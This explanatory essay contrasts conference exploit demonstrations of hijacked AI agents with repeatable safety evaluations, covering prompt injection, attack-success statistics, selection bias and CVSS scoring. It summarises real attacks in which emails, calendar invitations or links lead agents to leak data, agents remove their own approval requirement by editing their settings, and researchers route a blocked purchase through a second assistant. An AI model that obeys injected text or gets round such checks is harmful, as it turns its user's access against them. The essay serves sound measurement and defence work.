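# From security-conference exploit demonstrations to repeatable safety tests of AI agents

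## What an exploit demonstration is and what a safety evaluation is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and acts on the results. It might run commands on a computer, send email or fill in a web form. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and operate a web browser for a user. Anyone who can mislead such an agent may gain access to the files and accounts it uses.

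Evidence about this danger comes from two communities. Security researchers attack named products and report the successful attacks at conferences, on blogs or to the vendor. An exploit demonstration publicly shows that an attack worked at least once on a named product. Machine-learning researchers more often build safety evaluations, in which they run a set of tests on one or more systems and count how often something harmful happens. A demonstration and an evaluation can concern the same weakness but support quite different conclusions.

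### Prompt injection

Many attacks on agents rely on prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. These attacks work because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page the agent fetches all reach the language model as text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions from the material to be read. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example into a shop's chatbot. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working for someone else.

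Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection. In one harmless example, they built a small chat application on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and exposed it to text they had planted. The application began to answer its user in a pirate accent, which the user had not requested. In another trial, they gave the application a place to store notes. After a reset, it answered normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, and then the accent returned. An attacker trying to get the user's mail would exploit the same weakness.

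A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim. Ordinary phishing depends on a person opening an attachment or following a link, but an attack on an agent that reads incoming mail unprompted may require neither. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) describes one from the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Researchers from the security company Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey, and got it to email them customer records without anyone on the victim's side doing anything. The researchers attacked only their own replica, but it ran on Microsoft's real product.

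### Two vocabularies

Security researchers have established practices for handling flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws under published rules; Microsoft paid a bounty for the Copilot Studio flaw. A flaw may also receive a numbered entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that vendors and customers can check that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, using a fixed set of questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage can follow. Neither a CVE entry nor a CVSS score records how many times the attack was tried. Both can also mislead through severity inflation, where a flaw is rated or described as worse than its demonstrated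 impact supports.

Prompt injection doesn't fit these customs well. Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability, because people already knew that prompts easily steer language models.

The machine-learning terms describe measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can run on different systems. One example is AgentDojo, which plants injections in everyday office and banking tasks. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. The evaluator can decide whether an attempt succeeded with a state check, which is code that inspects files, records or messages after the run. For example, if an attack tries to make an agent forward private mail, the code checks the outbox for a message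 to an address the user never named, regardless of what the agent said it did.

A pinned environment and a matched control also make the comparison more reliable. A pinned environment is a stored copy of exact software versions, so that a test runs the same way later. A matched control is a copy of a test that lacks only the suspected cause of harm. For the pirate accent, the control would be the same model, question and web page without the planted text. If the accent still appeared, the injection would not explain it.

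### Existence and rate

From a demonstration one learns that something can happen on a particular product. An evaluation is meant to show how often it happens, for which systems and under which conditions. The distance between the two is easy to underestimate, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

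1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 2%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 87%. A researcher who tries that many times will therefore probably get a working demonstration of an attack that fails 98% of the time, and on stage it will look the same as an attack that nearly always works.

Showing only an attack's successes, without the failed attempts or the targets that resisted, makes it impossible to work out the attack's success rate. This cherry-picking can happen without bad faith, because conferences also select which attacks to present. In an interview, Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, said that the conference received thousands of submissions in 2026 and that an independent review board judges each for authenticity and relevance (Villamil, 2026, *Cybersecurity peer review powers Black Hat*). This review is a reason to believe that the attacks on stage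 are real, but it also makes the programme a poor sample of all the attacks that people tried, since a talk about an agent that resisted everything has less to offer the audience.

Speakers are often franker in their talks than in their programme entries. The software-security company Semgrep studied 2,295 talks from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Black Hat and two neighbouring events, DEF CON and BSides Las Vegas. Its report, *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), describes abstracts as pitches that hide doubts, whereas the 556 transcripts from 2025 were on average sceptical in tone. More than half of the programme was never recorded, however, so many spoken qualifications are lost. Arent (2026), in *Black Hat USA 2026*, a set of attendee's notes, praises one speaker for including the month in which the research went nowhere. That candour is welcome, but a success rate can't be calculated from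 it without the number of attempts.

A benchmark is not the better tool for every purpose. One success on a real product, with the vendor's defences in place, refutes a claim that the attack is impossible. No number of failed attempts can prove that it is impossible. If fifty independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be around 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Rates also describe only the attacks that the evaluator included, and a real attacker can write others. Even a low rate may not be reassuring, because someone who can send a thousand emails at almost no cost would expect about ten successes from an attack that works 1% of the time.

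Greshake and colleagues wrote that their injections often worked on the first attempt, which suggests a high success rate, but they left measuring it to future work. They explained that a proper measurement would have to account for how often a user's request triggers the planted text, how consistent the manipulation stays over a long conversation, and how results change across repeated outputs and differently worded prompts.

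### Why agent attacks are hard to rerun

Anyone can usually reproduce a classic software flaw, such as a browser crash caused by a malformed page, years later and without the vendor's help. They normally need only a copy of the same browser version and the page that crashed it. Exceptions include flaws that depend on exact timing.

An agent may behave differently when it is given the same input again, because a language model generates text piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly by chance. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Greshake and colleagues set it to zero in the applications they built, which reduces the variation but does not always remove it. They could not set the temperature of Bing Chat, the Microsoft search assistant they also attacked, and they conceded that exact reproduction was hard to guarantee there.

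A further difficulty with Bing Chat is that the vendor hosts it and can change the model, the filters or the hidden instructions without notice. Vendors often make such changes to fix a demonstrated exploit. Microsoft altered Copilot Studio so that Zenity's prompts stopped working, but Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told the Black Hat audience that an attacker could get round the block by rephrasing the same instructions. If Bargury is right, the original attack would now fail even though the weakness remains, so a test that uses only the published wording measures only whether the vendor has blocked that wording.

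Results also depend on details of the set-up that a short public account may leave out. Zenity's demonstration against Cursor, a programming tool, assumed that Cursor was connected to a company's issue tracker, that outsiders could feed text into that tracker through a support system, and that the user had let Cursor act without approving each step. A user who kept approvals on would have had a chance to stop the attack. Greshake and colleagues tested an injection against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It worked in small examples but lost much of its effect inside larger applications. Copilot's rules for selecting which code to include in its model's input were proprietary, so they could not say how feasible the attack was in practice.

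A pinned environment solves part of this. An evaluator can store the tools, files, prompts and settings, but usually cannot store a model that runs only on its vendor's computers. Greshake and colleagues published their test applications and made it easy to swap the model, so the tests can still be run even though OpenAI withdrew one of the two models they had used, text-davinci-003, in January 2024. Running those tests today shows how a newer model behaves, but gives little evidence about whether the 2023 observations were right. If an agent attack fails when rerun, the cause may be bad luck in a single run, a change by the vendor or a missing configuration detail. Telling these apart takes repeated runs on a preserved version of the model.

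### From browser bugs to agent talks

The difference between showing that a flaw exists and measuring how common flaws are predates language models. In July 2006 H.D. Moore, creator of the widely used attack toolkit Metasploit, published a browser flaw every day for a month. *A Month of Browser Bugs* (Schneier, 2006) reports that 25 of the 31 flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, two each in Mozilla's browser and Safari, and one each in Opera and Konqueror. When a reader suggested that researchers had spent more effort on the most widely used browser, Schneier agreed that this was almost certainly true and added that the data could not show that one browser was more secure than another.

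The 31 were also a selection from the hundreds of flaws that, according to The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006), Moore had found with five fuzzers, programs that feed altered data to an application and monitor how it reacts. Microsoft objected that researchers should report flaws to the vendor first, and stressed that many of these flaws only crashed the browser. Moore had warned software makers beforehand and thought their response slow. Four of the five fuzzers were public, which may have mattered more in the long run than the number of flaws, because other people could run the same tools on any browser or version. Moore compared two versions of Opera this way and found that 8.5 had failed in ten different ways, while 9.0 looked "pretty solid".

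Imitations followed. Edge (2006), in *November*, reported on a Month of Kernel Bugs (a kernel is the core of an operating system). The six Linux flaws listed by the middle of that month were all in filesystem code, the part the project's fuzzer tested. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger revived the format for AI agents with Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025).

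By then agents had become a staple of the security conferences. The figure in circulation for Black Hat 2026, 35 AI-related briefings out of 121 (29%), comes from *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026), a preview on the website of Straiker, a company that sells AI security. The organiser's announcement (Black Hat, 2026) promised "over 100" peer-reviewed briefings and named AI among the main themes, but gave no number of AI talks. The total is therefore plausible, but the 35 remains one vendor's classification, and a broad one. Of the talks that Rousseau lists by title, ten come under attacks on agents, and nine concern language models as tools for finding or exploiting flaws in other software. Citing the 35 as a count of talks about hijacked agents would overstate their number considerably.

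Semgrep's study is better evidence of growth because it applied the same 27 topic categories in both years. Across the three Las Vegas events, the share of talks about AI rose by ten percentage points between 2025 and 2026. Talks that combined AI with attack rose from 23 to 47, while those on AI and defence fell from 19 to 17. These figures reflect what researchers submit and committees accept, not how dangerous agents have become. Fashion plays some part in them. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) complained that AI and new marketing money had crowded out familiar risks such as those to industrial systems and mobile phones.

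The two communities have begun to present at the same conferences. A three-day conference in June 2026 included a keynote by Rehberger on exploiting agents, a report by OpenAI staff on real attacks, and a session on datasets and benchmarks (Stanford Security Lab, 2026). Some Black Hat speakers now report success rates as well as giving demonstrations. According to Arent's notes, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA reported a 66.1% success rate for a small open model trained to attack agents, against 68.2% for Anthropic's much more expensive Opus 4.5. Speakers from the security company Dreadnode presented a replay engine that makes an AI attacker's behaviour reproducible, although the attacker varies from run to run.

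## Case reports: demonstrations at security conferences

A medical case report describes a single patient, so it can show that a side effect exists but not how common it is. Conference talks about hijacked AI agents are the same kind of evidence. Two bodies of work are large enough to show what this evidence usually contains. The security company Zenity presented new attacks at Black Hat in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Johann Rehberger published his Month of AI Bugs in August 2025.

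### Zenity at Black Hat

In August 2024 Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury presented attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Microsoft's office software. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists six recorded demonstrations. In three of them, an outsider made someone else's Copilot send out sensitive data, give its user altered bank details while still citing the original files, or direct the user to a phishing site. According to Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Bargury said attackers could do this to people who had not opened an email or clicked a link.

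The other three demonstrations started from an employee's account that the attacker already controlled. Copilot then made the break-in more damaging, for instance by writing phishing emails to colleagues in the employee's style. Zenity also released the tool it had used, LOLCopilot. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues, 2024), the abstract for the talk, claims that the tool works in the default configuration of any organisation that has Copilot. This is a strong claim about the conditions for the attack, but the abstract gives no success rate.

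A year later, the targets included agents that could take actions as well as answer questions. Zenity named the new set of attacks AgentFlayer and announced it in a press release on 6 August (Zenity, 2025). The fullest account is Bargury's newsletter *Pwn the Enterprise*, which covers six products.

| Product | Outcome shown | What the victim did | Zenity's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Google Drive | Sent access keys from the victim's files to the attacker; gave bad advice in later conversations | Made an ordinary request | Zero-click |
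| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Gave out a company's customer records | Nothing | Zero-click |
| Cursor connected to Jira | Sent out credentials from a developer's machine | Asked Cursor to look up tickets | Zero-click |
| Salesforce Einstein | Changed customers' email addresses so that their mail went through the attacker | Asked about open cases | Zero-click |
| Google Gemini | Gave false payment details or a phishing link | Asked a question, then acted on the answer | One-click |
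| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gave a phishing link | Asked for a mail summary, then followed the link | One-click |

Bargury used "zero-click" more loosely than usual. The term normally means that the victim does nothing, but in the newsletter it means that users can do nothing tangible to protect themselves, while a one-click attack needs one ill-advised action. This distinction makes sense for planning a defence, since training could not stop sales staff from asking about their open cases. But the attack still requires a user to make such a request, so an evaluator measuring the success rate would need to know how often users do so and how much the wording matters.

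Bargury stated other conditions. The Einstein attack, for example, affected only customers who had enabled a certain type of action. The newsletter gives no version numbers or count of attempts, and it mentions no failures. Bargury also reported finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that outsiders could locate on the internet, and hundreds of company forms and mailboxes that feed outside text into Salesforce or Jira. Bargury did not report attacking them, so the figures count possible targets and don't show how many of the 3,500 agents would have leaked their data.

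The 2026 series, PleaseFix, concerned agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms while the user is logged in. Since the 1990s, browsers have enforced a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or acting on another. The policy does not restrain the agent, because the agent works across all the user's open sites with the user's permissions. Text on one site can therefore lead the agent to act on another. Zenity (2026) disclosed PleaseFix in a press release on 3 March and presented the full set of attacks at Black Hat in August.

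CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports attacks on five products. An email led Claude in Chrome to hand over Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive and compromise other accounts. In Perplexity's Comet, a calendar invitation gave the researchers access to local files and a password manager account. In Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot Edge, they reached developer tools on the user's machine, which an attacker might use to take control of the machine. A link on social media led OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to send phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account.

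Zenity's researchers published detailed accounts of the attacks on at least three of these browsers: Claude in Chrome, Comet and Atlas. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the user asks Comet to accept a meeting, and Comet sends the contents of a local file to the attacker. In one run Comet warned the user only after sending the data, and in another it gave no warning. The researchers say they reported the attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025 and confirmed the fix on 13 February 2026, almost six months before the Black Hat talk.

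Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* is more informative about failure. The researchers called Atlas the most hardened agentic browser they had tested. It refused a simple attack that had worked on Comet, and they had to get past four separate safeguards before it sent the WhatsApp messages. They also wanted it to buy something on Amazon with the victim's money. Atlas filled the basket and changed the delivery address, but it stopped at the final purchase button every time, and a couple of days' work did not change that. In the end they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did so. (Rufus then described the tablet it had ordered as an Xbox.)

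The post does not give the Atlas version number or the number of attempts. When the researchers changed computers, they happened to notice that Atlas was far more likely to go along with the attack on one machine than on the other. If the choice of computer affects the result, another team could follow the published account exactly and still get a different success rate.

### The Month of AI Bugs

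Rehberger worked on a broader range of products, mainly coding agents, which read a programmer's files, change them and run commands. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which cover fifteen named products, research agents in general and a finale. Six products (Windsurf, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer) account for eighteen of the posts. In most cases, the agent either sent private data to an outsider or ran an outsider's commands on the machine where it worked. The finale was AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spreads from one code repository to another through whichever coding agent opens it. Rehberger built an approval step into the virus and released it only on a demonstration repository.

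The posts describe flaws that overlap in their causes as well as in the products affected. The programmer Simon Willison summarised each of the first fifteen posts and found the same few patterns repeatedly (*The Summer of Johann*, 2025). One post described an ordinary programming error in an Anthropic file tool rather than prompt injection, and another researcher had reported that error independently.

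Rehberger called the most harmful pattern the AI Kill Chain. It begins with a prompt injection. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Finally, the agent calls a tool without asking the user. Requiring the user to approve each consequential action should break the chain at this last step, but in several products the agent could remove that requirement by editing its own settings.

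Rehberger's later paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports a total of over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. Its abstract attributes the worst outcomes, including running arbitrary code and planting lasting false memories, to "some of the evaluated agents". It also describes the paper as a synthesis of the most severe findings, so the examples were selected for severity.

The public material describes in words how often attacks worked, without saying how many times they were tried. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides for a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, Rehberger (2025) wrote that Devin often refused one form of an attack, while a reworked form "works consistently". Claude Code sometimes refused one variant, while another "always worked". According to the slides, Rehberger reported the Claude Code flaw on 26 May 2025 and Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June.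 These dates narrow down the vulnerable releases even without a version number.

### What a working attack establishes

Each of these demonstrations shows that a product people could buy or download did something harmful with its defences running. Several also revealed dangers in combinations of features. Amazon's Rufus and the purchase limit in OpenAI's Atlas each worked as intended, but together they let an attacker spend the victim's money. A tester who examined either assistant alone would have missed this problem.

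Benchmarks tend to miss such combinations because their designers have to think of each one in advance. AgentDojo's office and banking tasks, for instance, don't include a second company's assistant that will finish what the agent refuses to do. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) noted that earlier studies of prompt injection had mainly examined chatbots and question-answering systems, leaving a large gap in research on agents that act on the outside world. Coding agents were already in wide use, and Rehberger was attacking them one product at a time.

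Demonstrations can also suggest why a defence fails. Bargury separates soft boundaries from hard ones. A soft boundary relies on a judgement, such as a filter's estimate of whether a page looks malicious. A hard boundary is a restriction in code that makes an action impossible. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* (2025) explains that hard boundaries can stop some attacks reliably but also remove useful functions, and Zenity says that competition often leads vendors to relax them. The Atlas case fits this account because the four safeguards that failed were soft and the limit on the purchase button was hard. However, this is only one hard limit in one product, and the people testing it found a way round it after a couple of days. A proper test would compare two copies of an agent that differ only in the type of boundary.

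### Selection among attempts

The success rate is the most obvious thing missing from these reports. An attack that succeeds in 10% of independent tries will succeed at least once in twenty with probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

A researcher whose attack fails nine times out of ten would have an 88% chance of recording a convincing video within twenty tries. An attack that never fails would raise that chance to 100%, which is only about 1.14 times as high. The video therefore tells a viewer almost nothing about which of the two attacks it shows.

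Showing only the successful attempt is cherry-picking, and reporting the number of attempts would reduce the problem. If a researcher reported that the first success came on the twentieth try, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1% to 18%. This interval is wide, but it rules out a dependable attack. A success on the first try is less informative than it sounds, because it is compatible with any rate from 2.5% to 100%.

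The calculation assumes that the attack stays the same from one try to the next, but researchers often change it between tries. Zenity Labs described setting up two Google accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, and revising the attack on Comet after each result. The researchers argued that because nothing limits the number of private revisions, an attacker can revise the attack until it works reliably with many different user requests, and then needs only one attempt on the real target. If so, the failures during development are weak evidence about how reliable the finished attack is.

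The finished version of the attack was not measured. It may well work "reliably", but the researchers had tuned it against user requests whose results they had already seen. Machine-learning researchers avoid this problem by training a model on one set of examples and testing it on another. The equivalent here would be to stop changing the attack, collect new requests from people who had not seen it, and count the failures.

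### Selection among targets

Even a complete record of attempts on one product would not show how many other products withstood attack. If a team examines ten agents, each with a 20% chance of having a flaw the team can find, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one flaw. The audience at a talk about that flaw would learn nothing about the agents in which the team found none.

In a recap of Black Hat 2026, Zenity (2026) wrote that PleaseFix reached every major agentic browser the team tested. A list of all the browsers tested, including any that Zenity did not consider major, would let readers check whether some were unaffected. Rehberger went further when he announced the Month of AI Bugs, writing that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities (Embrace The Red). If that is true, he left out no resistant agents from those he reviewed, although he chose which ones to review.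 His statement also does not compare the severity of the flaws, which could range from leaking a file name to giving an attacker control of the whole machine.

The differences between products can be large. The abstract of *Pwning Agentic Browsers with PleaseFix* (2026), a version of the talk for a second conference, CODE BLUE, attributes a different weakness to nearly every browser. Comet opens the user's files, for instance, while Claude runs scripts on any site. The attacks on the five browsers included file theft, account takeover and control of the machine, but not every browser had all of these problems. Comet came closest, since Zenity used it to reach local files, a password manager account and developer tools on the user's machine. The attacks shown on Atlas included neither file theft nor control of the machine. Atlas has no access to local files, so the theft shown on Comet could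 not happen there in the same way.

University researchers have compared the same products with one another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how the agents in seven agentic browsers are allowed to read and act on web pages, and found that design decisions varied widely. A comparison of this kind can report products that behave well as well as those that behave badly. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes another systematic approach, an automated framework called AIShellJack. Its developers named the exact versions they attacked (Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102), gave the assistants ordinary tasks on five real codebases, and recorded which commands each assistant ran.

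Version numbers matter because a report can go out of date within days. Bargury wrote that Salesforce had closed the ticket on the Einstein attack, but Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025, according to The Decoder. By Salesforce's account, the attack no longer worked by the time the audience saw it in August.

Researchers sometimes retest earlier attacks. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that the 2024 attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot still worked a year later and also worked on Gemini. Rehberger told Google in February 2024 that its models followed instructions invisible to a human reader, and in December 2025 he reported that applications built on Gemini still did. These checks are good evidence that a weakness can outlast many updates. They do not show whether the updates made the attacks less likely to succeed, because there was no earlier success rate for comparison.

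### Selection by conferences and the press

Conference committees choose among the attacks that researchers submit, and the press then chooses among the talks. Researchers can also legitimately present the same work to different audiences, so anyone who measures the danger by counting talks will count the same experiments several times. PleaseFix had a press release in March, a Black Hat talk in August and a place in the CODE BLUE programme. Rehberger presented the Month of AI Bugs research at six conferences between August and December 2025.

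Press reports often omit the conditions under which an attack worked. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) says in its headline that a single email hijacked five AI browsers, but the article lists an email, a calendar invitation or a link. Fortune covered the Copilot talk in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024). Zenity did show Copilot automating phishing emails, but in one of the demonstrations where the attacker had already taken over an employee's account.

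The error can then enter databases that other researchers use. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) is an entry in its AI incident monitor. The entry's AI-generated summary describes the PleaseFix flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The explanation below it treats the WhatsApp messages as harm to users, but also calls the attack a proof of concept by researchers. The page includes a disclaimer that its contents should not be taken as the OECD's official view. Someone who reads the whole entry will understand that this was a demonstration, but a program that counts entries marked as harmful will count it as real harm to the public.

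### Commercial incentives

Zenity sells security for AI agents and markets its products alongside its research. Its *Black Hat USA* page for the 2024 conference advertised Bargury's talks with a booth number and a meeting request form. Its *AgentFlayer* (2025) page ended a list of compromised products with a button for booking a product demonstration. In the week of Black Hat 2026, the company announced a $125 million funding round led by the investment firm Norwest, which brought its total funding to about $185 million. It also gave three briefings, held talks at its booth and launched a free service for testing add-ons to agents. Zenity's recap described the research, the launch and the funding as "one argument told three ways" and invited readers to sign up for a demo.

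Zenity is not unusual among vendors at security conferences. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, offered a roundtable lunch with the researchers behind its Black Hat talk on Copilot. Forrester saw large booths at the conference from start-ups that had emerged from secrecy only a few months earlier, and said that funding does not indicate the quality of a product.

A company that sells separate protection for AI agents has reason to demonstrate dramatic attacks on well-known targets, and little reason to present an agent that resisted attack. It also benefits if customers believe that the makers of agents cannot solve the problem themselves. Bargury told CTech that PleaseFix "is not a bug we can patch away", a claim that would help sell separate protection.

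Still, the commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the choice of examples than to doubt that the examples are real. Willison, who had no part in Rehberger's project, looked at the flaws that vendors had left open and concluded that some of these systems were insecure by design, because a fix would have removed much of their usefulness. Perplexity reproduced the Comet attack before fixing it, so the evidence for that attack does not depend on Zenity's word. *Grand Theft Atlas* advises browser makers to build hard limits into their own code, which they could do without buying anything from Zenity.

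Researchers with nothing to sell also benefit from attention, because it brings speaking invitations and makes vendors more likely to answer their emails. For independent researchers, who can offer vendors little else, the replies may be more valuable than the invitations.

### In defence of the single success

Many security researchers would reply that a success rate is irrelevant when the aim is to get a flaw fixed. Perplexity did not need to know how often Comet leaked files before it blocked the agent's access to them. Publication can also pressure companies that ignore private reports. One stated aim of Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) is to expose unresponsive vendors and so encourage them to act.

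Attackers can also rehearse on their own accounts, as Zenity's researchers did, and a single success may make up for all their failures. In the WhatsApp demonstration, one hijacked browser sent a message to everyone in the victim's contact list, each of whom might trust it because it came from a friend. For a company deciding whether to connect an agent to its customer records, knowing that someone has already extracted all the records from such a system may be reason enough to wait. A demonstration is less useful for choosing between two agents or judging whether an expensive defence is worth buying, because those decisions depend on how much less often one option fails than the other.

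Practitioners do sometimes publish their failures. Arent praised Ori Lahav's Rubrik talk on Copilot for including a fruitless month in research that ended with interactive control of somebody else's assistant. Telling the story in order gave the audience an idea of the effort a skilled attacker would need.

Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* is a less clear example than its title suggests. Rehberger reported paying $500 for a month's access to Devin and gaining full control of the machine on which it works. He mentioned obstacles. In early trials, for example, Devin would quickly stop the program he had got it to run. But the $500 is the only figure he gave for the effort, and he remarked that attacks on such agents often work on the first try. The purchase button in *Grand Theft Atlas* remains the best published example of a failed attack in either body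 of work, because the researchers named the defence that held and said roughly how long they had spent trying to get past it.

Such reports would be far more useful if the researcher ran the finished attack twenty more times, unchanged, on a stated version of the product and published the number of failures. If all twenty runs succeeded, the true success rate under those conditions would be at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

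## Severity scores and records of real attacks

A company that hears of a new attack on an agent it uses must decide how urgently to respond, usually without knowing how often the attack works. The company may have a CVSS severity score for the flaw, and it can check whether anyone has seen criminals exploit it. Security teams developed both guides for conventional software, and either can make an attack on an agent look more or less dangerous than the evidence supports.

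### The arithmetic of a CVSS score

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit, maintains CVSS. The current version is 4.0, but many records use version 3.1, in which a scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four concern exploitability, or how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, whether the attack needs special conditions, what kind of account the attacker needs, and whether another person must take part. Three concern impact: whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality), alter it (integrity) or make a service unusable (availability). The eighth concerns scope, or whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component into something under separate security control.

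Every answer except scope has a weight between 0 and 1. The weights are fixed, except that an attack needing an account with low or high privileges gets a larger weight if scope changes. The four exploitability weights give

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

and the weights for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) give

loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).

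If scope is unchanged, impact is 6.42 × loss, and the base score is impact plus exploitability. If scope changes, impact is 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)^15, and the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability. Both results are capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or above count as Critical.

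### Two scores for EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security gave the name EchoLeak to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider's email could lead Copilot to disclose data from the recipient's organisation. Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it 9.3, or Critical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), rated it 7.5, or High. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the official records, which contain both scores.

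| Question | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality loss | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity loss | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability loss | None (0) | None (0) |
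| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

NIST and Microsoft rated the attack equally easy to carry out, so both scores use an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. NIST's impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6, so its score is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft's ratings give a loss of 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or about 0.66, which the changed-scope formula converts to an impact of about 4.7. Microsoft's score is therefore 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or 9.3 after rounding.

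The whole gap of 1.8 points therefore comes from two judgements. NIST's score would have been 8.6 if it had accepted only the change of scope, and 8.2 if it had accepted only the loss of integrity.

Scope could be scored either way. Copilot draws on mail and files that other services hold, so the damage arguably went beyond Copilot itself. But one could also argue that no separate security boundary gave way, because Copilot read only what its user was already entitled to read. On integrity, the public description mentions only that an attacker could disclose information, which favours NIST's answer, though Microsoft may have known of an unpublished way to alter data. The description is a single sentence and the record gives neither scorer's reasons, so an outsider can't settle the matter.

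Similar Copilot flaws have also received different scores. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists an information leak in Copilot's Business Chat at 7.5, with the same eight answers that NIST gave for EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot leak at 9.3, with the same eight answers that Microsoft gave for EchoLeak. A customer who sorted the two by CVSS score would treat the second as more urgent, even though Microsoft's separate severity label is "Critical" for both.

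Microsoft and NIST both scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, although the planted email took effect only when the victim asked Copilot something that led it to read that email. EchoLeak is therefore zero-click only in Bargury's looser sense. A stricter scorer could count the victim's question as interaction, which would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5.

### What the score leaves out

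None of the eight questions covers how often the model complies. The closest is attack complexity, which has only two answers, Low and High. If NIST had chosen High for EchoLeak, the score would have fallen from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack worked nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

In practice, scorers may not apply even that reduction. NIST publishes comparisons of its own ratings with those of the organisations that submit CVEs. When it changes a submitter's complexity rating from High to Low, its standard reason is that it found no race condition (an attack that depends on exact timing), no secret specific to the installation and no need to intercept traffic. A model's tendency to refuse is none of these, so by this reasoning an agent that obeys a malicious email once in a hundred times would get the same complexity rating as one that always obeys.

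The impact answers are also difficult, because they depend on what each company lets its agent do. Suppose the same injection works on two copies of a customer-service agent. One copy can read only public help pages, so the attacker gains nothing and the score is 0. The other runs under an account that can open every customer's file. That copy scores 7.5 with NIST's answers for EchoLeak. The language model is equally vulnerable in both, but the second company could remove most of the danger by giving the agent only the rights of the customer it is talking to.

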